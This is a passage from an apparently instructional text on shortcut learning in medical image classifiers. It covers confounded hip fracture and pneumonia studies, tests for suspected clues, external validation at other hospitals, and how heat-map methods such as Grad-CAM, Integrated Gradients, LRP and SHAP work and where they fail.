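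Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, collected 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of them with a fracture. Networks could use the image to predict all 19 other variables the team tested, including the scanner model (AUROC 1.00) and whether the doctor had ordered the scan as a priority (0.79). The image predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.78. Hospital variables such as the scanner and the priority of the order predicted it better without any image, with an AUROC of 0.89.

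To see what the image network relied on, the researchers left it unchanged and varied the test set. For each new version, they chose patients without fractures who more closely resembled the patients with fractures.

| Patients matched on | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient traits, including weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Patient traits and hospital variables | 0.52 |

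When neither the patient's traits nor the hospital's routines could help, the network did no better than chance. It was trained on only 572 fracture images, which may be why it relied so heavily on easier clues. Another group's hip fracture network kept an AUROC of 0.99 on a matched test set, although Badgeley and colleagues had fewer variables to match for that test. Most hospital data probably contain clues like these, but a classifier doesn't have to depend on them.

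### Three tests for a suspected clue

**Predict the clue from the image.** This test shows whether a network could pick up the clue at all.

1. Record the clue for every image, for example "drain" or "no drain".
2. Split by patient and train a network to predict the clue instead of the disease.
3. Freeze the actual disease classifier, replace its last layer, and train only the new layer to predict the clue.
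4. Compare both results with guessing.

If the second step fails on a large dataset, the clue is probably not a serious threat. If it succeeds, that shows only that a network can detect the clue. The Dartmouth researchers, quoted by Health Imaging, say that learning to spot such variables "merely establishes potential". Success at the third step shows that the disease classifier has encoded the clue.

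Another test is to compare a classifier's performance with and without the clue, ideally using the same patient twice, as in the ink experiment. Pathologists can do something similar by digitising one slide on several scanners. Phuntsho and colleagues describe a method that trains on these paired scans to make the features agree across scanners. In predicting a gene mutation, the method cut the variation between scanners from 0.389 to 0.121 and raised the AUROC from 0.738 to 0.768.

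When pairs aren't available, the developer divides the test set into four groups:

| | Clue present | Clue absent |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased | Share caught | Share caught |
| Healthy | Share cleared | Share cleared |

A classifier that relies on the clue flags a larger share of patients with the clue than of patients without it, among both the diseased and the healthy. The false alarms among healthy patients matter because a higher detection rate alone could mean that patients with the clue have more obvious disease. In the photoacoustic study, the classifier trained with φ at −0.5 correctly classified healthy people at rates that differed by 50 percentage points between the two machines.

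The same table can be made for sex, age group or any other recorded trait, but a result from one dataset may not hold in another. The pneumothorax networks of Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues scored higher for women than for men, but two earlier chest X-ray studies reported the opposite.

**Balance the clue and retrain.** This test also offers a possible repair.

1. Remove training images until the clue is equally common among diseased and healthy patients.
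2. Retrain, and train a second classifier on a random subset of the same size.
3. Test both on a set in which the clue is balanced too.

Training on a random subset shows how much performance falls just because there are fewer images. If the classifier trained on balanced data does better than the one trained on the random subset when both take the balanced test, then the link in the original data between the disease and another feature, such as the machine used, was hurting performance. Equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients are not enough to remove that link, because all the images of diseased patients could still come from one machine.

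Balancing worked in the photoacoustic study, but it can discard a lot of data, and it deals only with clues that the developer has recorded. In the knee study, removing one source of signal mostly led the networks to use another. Balancing can also remove useful information. Phuntsho and colleagues note that a scanner or hospital may be associated with more severe disease, so forcing a model to ignore it can suppress real medical information.

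### Why encoding a clue is not the same as using it

Researchers often find that they can read a patient's age or race from a classifier's features and conclude that the classifier relies on it. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, devised an experiment to check that inference. They trained networks to detect effusion, fluid around the lung, on chest X-rays. A new layer on top of the frozen features could predict age with an average error of 11.9 years. Always guessing the mean age gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained specifically to predict age managed 6.4. The classifier therefore carried some information about age, and its error rates also varied with age. Their test, called ShorT, asks whether the first fact explains the second:

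1. Add a second output that predicts age from the same features as the disease output.
2. Multiply the age output's training signal by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the features carry more information about age, a negative one pushes it out, and zero gives the ordinary classifier.
3. Train many versions. The study used 25 factors and five random starts for each, or 125 networks.
4. For each network, measure how accurately a new layer can predict age and how unevenly the disease errors fall across ages.
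5. Check whether the networks with more age information are also the more uneven ones.

To measure unevenness, the researchers fitted one logistic curve for how the share of diseased patients caught changes with age, and another for the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged. With slopes b₁ and b₂,

s = (|b₁| + |b₂|) / 2.

A value of zero means that neither rate rises or falls with age. For small values, performance changes by a factor of about e^(10s) per decade, so s = 0.02 means a change of about 22% per decade (e^0.2 ≈ 1.22).

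The researchers ran the test on the original data and on two altered versions, one with a larger age gap between patients with and without effusion and one with almost no gap. They measured age information by the error in predicting age, so a larger error means less information, and a negative correlation points to a shortcut.

| Training data | Age gap | Correlation between age error and unevenness |
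|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 years | −0.22 |
| Biased | 11 years | −0.67 |
| Balanced | about 0 | 0.12 (not significant) |

Among networks that encoded age equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, those trained on balanced data varied by only 1.6% per decade of age, while those trained on biased data varied by 47%. Measuring only how well the features predicted age would not have revealed this difference.

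ShorT can also provide evidence against a shortcut. In the data for a skin classifier, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The classifier's features encoded age strongly, and its errors varied a lot with age, but changing the amount of age information made no significant difference to that variation (correlation −0.18, p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues suggest other causes, such as acne looking different in older people or too few older examples. Their conclusion seems a little too firm, because the acne correlation is nearly as large as the −0.22 they count as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data. The p-value also depends on how many networks they trained.

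The method needs a record of the trait, enough patients in each group, and training factors that change how much the network encodes the trait. It detects a shortcut but doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does. It also defines shortcuts more narrowly than usual. A trait counts as one only if relying on it makes the errors uneven without improving performance much, which allows for legitimate use of age.

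Newer software makes encoding easier to measure, but it doesn't show whether the classifier uses the encoded information. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 detection methods in one free package. Three of the methods raised an alarm every time on artificial data that contained no shortcut, so the package relies on agreement among several. But it defines a shortcut as information about a trait that remains in the features after accounting for the diagnosis, and Brown's balanced networks had plenty of that without being unfair. An alarm is therefore a reason to run one of the tests of whether the classifier uses the information. The paper blurs this distinction when it cites the hip study as showing that the scanner predicted fractures perfectly, because the perfect score was for identifying the scanner from the image.

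### Finding clues that nobody recorded

All these tests require someone to suspect a particular clue first. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of finding subgroups that nobody has labelled. In the first, a specialist lists the important subtypes in advance and labels the test set accordingly. When this was done for a hip fracture classifier, the classifier was found to catch 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. This is a weakness rather than a shortcut, but the average hid it in the same way. In the second, a specialist looks for a pattern in the classifier's mistakes, which is how the drains were found. This takes less labelling but works only if the pattern is visible and common enough to notice.

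The third way is to let a program group the images by their features and compare error rates between groups. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in a high-error group had drains, against 84% in a low-error group, so a radiologist comparing them would probably have spotted the difference. On X-rays of limbs, the same program failed to separate images with metal implants, which made up 29% of one group and 26% of the other, even though the classifier did much better on those images than on average.

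*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that grouping can fail because training encourages a network to discard irrelevant variation, so the features may no longer show what went wrong. Dividing patients by recorded traits can also miss failures, since *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that failures don't always correspond to the information developers have. For example, patient records rarely mention image noise or sharpness, and a developer may discover their effect only when images arrive from a different scanner.

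## Testing on patients from other hospitals

In an external test, developers run the finished classifier on images of patients from a hospital that supplied no training data. This can expose a shortcut that nobody suspected, because a cue that accompanies disease at one hospital often doesn't at another.

### Choosing a hospital that breaks the link

Take a classifier that flags every image with a certain marker and uses nothing else. If a share p₁ of diseased patients and a share p₀ of healthy patients have the marker, then

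AUROC = 0.5 + (p₁ − p₀) / 2.

In the made-up hospital described earlier, p₁ was 0.9 and p₀ was 0.1, so the AUROC was 0.9. The AUROC falls to 0.5 at a hospital where the marker is equally common in both groups, and below 0.5 where healthy patients have it more often. A real classifier usually combines the marker with some signs of disease, so its AUROC falls less.

The external hospital therefore has to differ in p₁ − p₀, and not every new hospital will. A developer who suspects the scanner needs a hospital that uses another manufacturer or assigns its scanners differently. A developer who suspects the urgency of the scan needs test patients who arrive by another route, such as a screening programme instead of an emergency department. Differences in prevalence matter most when the training images come from several hospitals or departments, because an image's origin then helps predict its label.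 In every case, it helps to count how often the cue appears among diseased and healthy external patients before running the classifier.

Each test hospital should also supply both diseased and healthy patients. Otherwise the external test contains a shortcut of its own.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The team trained a standard convolutional network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, and tested it on separate patients. They kept all the Indiana images for the external test. The table gives the AUROC.

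| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at NIH or Mount Sinai did significantly worse at the other hospital. Their drops in Indiana were not significant, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so a real drop could easily have gone undetected.

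The 0.931 looks odd, because the same network scored only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two halves of that test. The explanation lies in how the AUROC pairs patients. In about 73% of the pairs in the pooled test, the diseased patient comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. A program that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all those pairs right. It ties on the 25% of pairs in which both patients come from the same hospital, and each tie counts as half:

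0.73 + 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.86.

Zech and colleagues tested such a program, and it scored 0.861 without using the images at all.

A network can easily learn to identify the hospital an image came from. One that the team trained to do this was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right helped, but the network didn't need them. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of 36 regions on average.

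To test whether the difference in prevalence caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUROC, both hospitals pooled | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
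| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the internal and external scores were similar. Unequal rates raised the internal score by up to 16 points but did not raise the Indiana scores. Those scores seem to have fallen, though 39 cases are too few to be sure.

Developing a classifier for a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

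The network trained on data from both hospitals had the largest drop, from 0.931 to 0.815, but also the highest score in Indiana. That lead may be due to chance. Still, a developer choosing among the three networks should compare their external scores rather than their drops, since a large drop can mean that the internal score was inflated.

### COVID-19 and the worst case

In 2020, many groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. COVID-19 images were scarce, so these groups often took them from one source and the images without COVID-19 from another. A network can then succeed by recognising the source instead of the disease. Joseph Janizek, a researcher quoted by the University of Washington's computer science school, called this situation "worst-case confounding" (Allen School, 2021).

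In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a network and trained it on two datasets. They built Dataset I in the usual way. For Dataset II, they took all the images from one Spanish region, which they expected to reduce the problem.

| | Dataset I | Dataset II |
|---|---|---|
| Source of COVID-19 images | Figures in papers and websites | Several hospitals around Valencia |
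| Source of other images | NIH | One hospital in Valencia |
| Front-to-back X-rays in the COVID-19 source | 26% | 58% |
| Front-to-back X-rays in the other source | 40% | 5% |
| AUROC on new images from the same dataset | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| AUROC on the other dataset | 0.76 | 0.70 |

DeGrave and colleagues describe the drop for Dataset I as a loss of half the performance, meaning the part above guessing:

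(0.992 − 0.76) / (0.992 − 0.5) ≈ 47%.

For Dataset II the same calculation gives 60%, so collecting images from one region didn't help. One reason the external test was so revealing may be the direction of the X-ray beam, which affects how the heart and shoulders appear. The rows on front-to-back X-rays show that its link with COVID-19 reverses between the datasets. A network that learned this cue from one dataset and used it on the other would do worse than guessing.

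The team then drew heat maps. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted arrows, the corners of the image, the diaphragm or the letters that mark left and right.

To see more broadly how images with and without COVID-19 differed, the researchers trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to make images from each group look like the other. One part of the GAN edits images without COVID-19, while another learns to distinguish the edited images from real COVID-19 ones, and each improves against the other. A second editor works in the opposite direction, and training penalises both editors if applying one after the other doesn't restore the original image. The GAN made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a real sign of the disease. It also added and removed text markers and changed the brightness of the image borders.

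On translated images, the classifiers' AUROC fell from above 0.99 to 0.14 on Dataset I and 0.11 on Dataset II, so they usually gave an image the score of its new group. The GAN must therefore have changed most of the features the classifiers used. This doesn't show how much each feature contributed, because the GAN changed lungs and markers together.

Editing one feature at a time gives clearer evidence. When the researchers put the marker from a COVID-19 image onto an image without COVID-19, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50%. The reverse swap lowered the estimate for the COVID-19 image but left it near 99%. In another image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in COVID-19 images, raised the estimate from about 1 in 76,000 to nearly 1%. Each edit changed the estimate more than almost all of 1,000 random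 patches of the same size did. However, the researchers chose these few images, and swapping markers that the heat maps had not highlighted made no significant difference. The edits therefore show that the network relied on markers in some images, but not how often.

In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers recommend that every institution supply both positive and negative cases. For *“KAIZEN” method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis*, Okada, Umemura and colleagues (2024) collected CT scans of COVID-19, other lung diseases and normal lungs from 12 Japanese emergency centres. On validation data, their AUROC was 0.989 for single slices and 0.982 for whole scans. It fell to 0.958 and 0.953, respectively, on an external test of 406 consecutive patients. CT shows more than an X-ray,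 so better data collection may not be the only reason for these results.

### What a drop can mean

A shortcut is only one possible reason a classifier scores lower at another hospital. The classifier may be poorly calibrated for the new hospital, the patients there may be harder to diagnose, or the hospitals may define the disease differently.

Calibration is the easiest to check. If the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, stays about the same but the classifier misses many more cases or raises many more false alarms, the threshold probably needs adjusting with local data. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026) set thresholds so that four models each caught 95% of the tuberculosis cases in one set of chest X-rays. On four other sets, the same thresholds still caught 95% in only 4 of 16 tests. Poor calibration can accompany a shortcut, since a network that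 has learned Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate will overestimate the risk at NIH.

Case mix can lower the AUROC even within one dataset. Akhtar and colleagues tested four models on the same 200 tuberculosis images, combined first with images from 800 healthy people and then with images from 800 people who had other illnesses. The AUROC was lower in the second test for all four models, by 0.075 to 0.306. The largest drop, from 0.953 to 0.647, was for MedSigLIP, a medical model from Google. A fair comparison between hospitals therefore uses similar patients at both, as in the matched tests of the hip fracture network. A rise in AUROC may also reflect case mix. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* describes an eye tumour model whose AUROC rose from 0.864 in internal testing to 0.931 in external testing, possibly because the patient groups differed.

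Hospitals can label images differently even when their patients are alike. Mount Sinai's labelling program counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility, while the other two sites were stricter. One way to check for this is to have the same radiologists relabel a sample from each hospital using one definition. DeGrave and colleagues did something similar with existing labels, counting COVID-19 in Dataset II only where a radiologist had noted signs of it. Training on those labels raised the network's external AUROC only from 0.70 to 0.74, so the labels explained little of the drop.

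An external test score can also be compared with that of a classifier trained at the external hospital. On Mount Sinai's patients, the NIH network scored 0.695 and the network trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802, which suggests that these patients weren't unusually hard to diagnose. But the local network may have learned Mount Sinai's own shortcuts and labelling habits, so its higher score may partly reflect those.

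If none of these checks explains the drop, a shortcut is the most likely cause. Confirming it still requires changing the suspected cue in the images, or balancing the cue across classes and retraining the model.

### Shortcuts that both hospitals share

Some shortcuts survive the move to another hospital. Suppose that 80% of pneumonia patients and 30% of other patients have portable X-rays, at both the training hospital and the external one. A classifier that detects only whether the X-ray is portable then has the same AUROC at both:

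0.5 + (0.8 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.75.

This looks like successful external validation, although the classifier has learned nothing about pneumonia. Testing it on portable X-rays alone would lower the AUROC to 0.5. Chest drains raise the same problem, since hospitals everywhere use them. An external test can expose a cue that hospitals share only if the developer selects patients among whom the cue is not correlated with the disease.

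DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at hospitals that had supplied no training images. They conclude that only a minority of their COVID-19 network's performance came from real signs of the disease. That is plausible, since about half the performance disappeared on images from other hospitals, and shortcuts that also work at those hospitals could account for some of the rest. But they didn't measure how much of the rest depended on such shortcuts.

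### Whether the gap has narrowed

*Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review whose externally tested studies date mostly from 2018 and 2019, could compare internal and external results in 77 cases. Performance fell by 6% on average, with changes ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. The drop was 10% or less in 78% of the studies.

More recent results look similar. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* covers six studies published from 2022 to 2025 and reports mostly small drops, such as a fall in AUROC from 0.95 to 0.91 for prostate cancer. Six studies are too few to establish a trend, and developers with strong models may be more willing to test them externally. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, from 2026, raises that possibility and reports that only 18.8% of studies did any external testing.

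Results from a single external hospital can also be misleading. In *Discrimination of ground‐glass nodular lung adenocarcinoma pathological subtypes via transfer learning*, a classifier for hazy lung nodules had an AUROC of 0.92 on internal patients. Its AUROC was lower on external patients and differed significantly between two external groups.

Classifiers can still fail severely on data from elsewhere. Akhtar and colleagues trained a conventional network to detect tuberculosis, and its AUROC fell from 0.999 on the source dataset to 0.629 on both external datasets. In the external datasets, all the patients without tuberculosis had normal X-rays, while in the source dataset half of them had other illnesses. That difference should have made the external tests easier, so it can't explain the drop.

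#### General-purpose models

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text and can score how well an X-ray matches a written description, without any training for the particular disease. On the same two external datasets, the two best models in the tuberculosis study had AUROCs between 0.907 and 0.976, far above the conventional network's 0.629. They did much worse when the comparison patients were ill. On a Vietnamese collection, MedSigLIP's AUROC was 0.918 for distinguishing tuberculosis patients from people with no abnormal finding, but 0.331 for distinguishing them from people with pneumonia, so it usually gave the pneumonia patients higher tuberculosis scores. Results also depended on how the description was worded, and another model, CheXficient, fell from an AUROC of 0.795 to 0.622 on one dataset when the researchers rephrased it.

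It is also hard to know whether a test of such a model is external. CheXficient's developers had used the Vietnamese collection in training, and nobody can fully check the huge collections used to train the other models. Broad training also doesn't necessarily remove traces of where an image came from. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) could still use their models' features to predict which part of a collection an image belonged to, although they had no verified hospital labels.

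*Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays (2026)* reports that its model also outperformed others at writing X-ray reports on two external collections. This doesn't rule out a drop in its performance, because all the models could have done worse on the external data.

Hospitals also can't recalibrate a model that answers only "present" or "absent", because it gives no score to adjust. In *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared such answers with the labels of three institutions in the United States and Spain. They made 36 comparisons between institutions, covering two models and six findings. The false-positive rate differed significantly in 23 of them and the false-negative rate in 24, and the two models shared only about a third of these differences. A hospital therefore can't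 infer one model's local errors from another's. Yu and colleagues also tried estimating each model's reliability from 25 to 200 locally labelled findings. The simple methods worked about as well as any, but intervals meant to contain the true result 95% of the time contained it only 87% of the time.

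## Drawing a heat map

An external test can show that a classifier relies on some feature other than the disease, but not where in the image that feature is. Heat maps help locate it by estimating how much each region influences the output. Researchers define that influence in several ways, so two methods can produce different maps from the same network and scan.

### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for networks that end in a simple way. Such a network adds up the values in each of its last feature maps, multiplies each total by a weight for the class, and adds the results. If f_k(x, y) is the value of feature map k at position (x, y), and w_k is that map's weight for the class, the class score is

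S = Σ_k w_k Σ_x,y f_k(x, y).

The order of the two sums doesn't matter. Adding over the feature maps first gives one number for each position:

M(x, y) = Σ_k w_k f_k(x, y).

M is the heat map. Its values add up to the score S, leaving aside any constant that the network adds at the end, so each value is one position's contribution to the score. The last step is to enlarge M to the size of the image. Each class has its own weights and therefore its own map. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the rounded top and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat part below.

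Networks with more complicated final layers need rebuilding and retraining before CAM will work. This lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points in most of the networks Zhou and colleagues tried.

### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) avoided the rebuilding by replacing the weights with gradients, which software can compute for any convolutional network in a backward pass, from the output towards the input. A gradient here is the rate at which the class score changes with a value in a feature map.

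1. Run the image through the network. Keep the feature maps A_k of the last convolutional layer and the class score y, before the network converts it to a value between 0 and 1.
2. For every position (i, j) in every feature map, compute the gradient ∂y/∂A_k(i, j).
3. Average the gradients over the Z positions in each map to get its weight: α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i,j ∂y/∂A_k(i, j).
4. Add the weighted maps and set negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU: L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k).
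5. Enlarge L to the size of the image and lay it over the scan in colour.

Take two feature maps of 2 by 2 values, written row by row, with weights 0.5 and −0.2:

A₁ = [[0, 2], [0, 1]] and A₂ = [[3, 0], [1, 0]]

0.5 × A₁ − 0.2 × A₂ = [[−0.6, 1], [−0.2, 0.5]]

L = [[0, 1], [0, 0.5]]

The left column counted against the class, but in the finished map it looks as if it had no influence. If the class is "malignant", the left column might have shown calcium, a sign that a nodule is benign, and a viewer couldn't tell from the map that it had counted against malignancy.

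Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because they tend to mark other objects in everyday photographs. Keeping them raised the error in locating objects from 59.65% to 74.98%. The reason for removing them is weaker when the choice is between benign and malignant, because a radiologist wants to see the evidence for both. A second map, drawn with the sign of every gradient reversed, can show the evidence that the first leaves out. In the example, this map is [[0.6, 0], [0.2, 0]].

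Draelos and Carin (2020) describe a different problem, caused by the averaging in step 3, in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Suppose the four gradients that average to the weight of 0.5 are [[2, 0], [0, 0]]. The score then responds only to the top-left value of the first feature map, which is zero. The values of 2 and 1 on the right have no effect on the score, yet Grad-CAM puts all its heat there.

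Their alternative, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each value by its own gradient before adding up the maps. The first feature map in the example then contributes nothing at any position. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM highlights only positions that raise the class score if the developer applies it to the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in a single fully connected layer (one weighted sum per class). On photographs, Grad-CAM's highlighted areas were often larger and rounder than HiResCAM's.

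For many medical classifiers, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical heat maps after scaling. Standard ResNet and DenseNet networks have the simple final layers that CAM requires, so the gradient is the same at every position in a feature map and averaging it loses no information. The heat maps can differ if the developer replaces those layers with more complex ones.

### Working back to the pixels

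The CAM methods stop at a coarse grid of feature-map positions. Other methods carry the calculation back to individual pixels.

#### Input gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the gradient of the class score S with respect to each pixel I(i, j) and dropped the sign:

M(i, j) = |∂S/∂I(i, j)|.

For a colour image, the method keeps the largest of the three values at each pixel, one for each colour channel. The result measures sensitivity, or how much the classifier's score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter or darker.

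Sensitivity can be zero even where a feature decided the outcome. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1. Similarly, a network already certain about an obvious tumour may barely respond to small changes in it. Input-gradient maps also tend to look like random speckle. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise to copies of the image and averaging their maps.

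#### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solved the flatness problem by following the score all the way from an empty image to the real one. The developer chooses a baseline image x′, such as a black one, and fades it gradually into the scan x. For pixel i and a network with output F,

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the scan), and the integral is the pixel's average gradient along the way. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5:

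(2 − 0) × 0.5 = 1.

The pixels' values add up to the whole change in the output, F(x) − F(x′). Developers approximate the integral with 20 to 300 steps and can check the result by comparing the map's sum with this change. A large gap means they need more steps.

The method's weak point is the baseline. If the baseline is black, x_i − x′_i is zero for every black pixel, so those pixels get no credit even if the network relies on them. This is a problem when the disease is a collapsed lung, because the air around the lung looks black on an X-ray. A grey baseline causes the same problem for grey pixels. Developers can also choose the wrong baseline by accident. *When Explanations Lie*, a tutorial on children's chest X-rays, scales brightness from −1 to 1, so an image filled with zeros is grey, and a black image needs a value of −1 at every pixel.

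#### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divided the output itself among the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and passes it backwards. Each unit j in the network shares its portion R_j among the units i that fed into it, in proportion to what each one contributed. That contribution, z_ij, is the value of unit i times the weight of its connection to j. One common rule is

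R_i = Σ_j R_j × z_ij / (z_j + ε × sign(z_j)), where z_j = Σ_i z_ij.

If a unit holds a portion of 1 and received contributions of 3 and 1, it passes back 0.75 and 0.25. If it received 3 and −2.9 instead, the contributions add up to only 0.1, and without ε the shares would be 30 and −29. Setting ε to 1 reduces the shares to about 2.7 and −2.6, but they no longer add up to 1.

LRP keeps the sign of each pixel's contribution, which Grad-CAM discards. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies LRP to tissue slides, coloring pixels red if they count toward the class and blue if they count against it. That study set ε to 1 in the final layer and used a different rule for the convolutional layers.

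Mixing rules is normal, but it makes the map depend partly on the developer's choices. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different maps for two networks that produce the same output for every possible image. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider the standard rules safe from this problem in certain families of network, though custom rules may not be. They also note that some rules can assign relevance to a feature that the network doesn't use.

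### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion needs no gradients. The developer covers one square of the image, runs the classifier again, and records how far the output falls:

influence of square R = f(image) − f(image with R covered).

A square covers one part of the image at a time, and the heat map shows how much the classifier's output drops at each position. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used a grey square on photographs. In a picture of a car, the most active feature map responded to the lettering, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. A strong response inside the network is therefore a poor guide to what determines the output.

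The size of the square affects how sharp or smooth the heat map is. Selvaraju and colleagues tried six sizes from 10 to 90 pixels and preferred 35 as a compromise. A more serious problem is that a partly covered scan is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because of the square itself rather than what it hides. On a dark lung, a grey square might even look like a dense growth.

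Occlusion also misses evidence when other evidence in the image is enough to produce the same output. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if it finds a nodule, a skin marker or both, and 0 otherwise. On a scan with both, covering either one leaves the output at 1, so the map shows no influence for either.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, deals with backups by trying combinations. For images, the developer usually divides the picture into M regions of similar pixels. If f(T) is the output when only the regions in the set T are visible, the value of region i is

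φ_i = Σ_T [|T|! × (M − |T| − 1)! / M!] × [f(T with i added) − f(T)].

The sum covers every set T that leaves out region i, and |T| is the number of regions in the set. The formula is equivalent to revealing the regions one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the output rises when region i appears. In the example, the output rises from 0 to 1 when either the nodule or the marker appears, and the other then adds nothing. Each appears before the other in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5.

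Calculating Shapley values exactly for M regions requires 2^M versions of the image, or about a million for 20 regions. Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of these combinations, and Deep SHAP uses a faster backward calculation specific to neural networks. Both usually fill in hidden regions as if they were independent of the visible ones. Neighbouring parts of a lung are not independent, so many of the test images are anatomically impossible. The choice of regions also limits the map's detail, because a nodule and healthy tissue in the same region get the same score.

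Even methods with a firm mathematical basis can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, whose baselines are both 0 and whose actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it determines the output. The averaging behind SHAP gives each input half, because the output stays at 0 until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

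### Attention in transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each one as a list of numbers. In every layer, the model updates each patch's list with a weighted mixture of information from all the patches. The weights, which add up to 1, are called attention. Developers can display them over the image without further calculation, which makes them a tempting substitute for a heat map.

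But an attention weight shows how much the network takes from a patch, not what the patch contains. Suppose that one patch has a weight of 0.9 and carries the value 0, while another has a weight of 0.1 and carries the value 10. Their contributions are

0.9 × 0 = 0 and 0.1 × 10 = 1.

The patch with less attention supplies the entire contribution, which later layers may ignore or count against the class. Attention weights are never negative, and a standard classifier produces one set of them for all classes, so the same heat map would have to explain both "benign" and "malignant". Sarpong and Commey also cite work showing that different attention patterns can lead to nearly the same prediction.

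Attention rollout averages each layer's attention table with one that lets every patch keep its own information, then multiplies the averaged tables together. This traces how information could have travelled through the network, but the result is still not specific to any class. A version of LRP for transformers is better for explaining a diagnosis because it starts from the class score and works back through both the attention and the other parts of each layer.

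### Choices that change the picture

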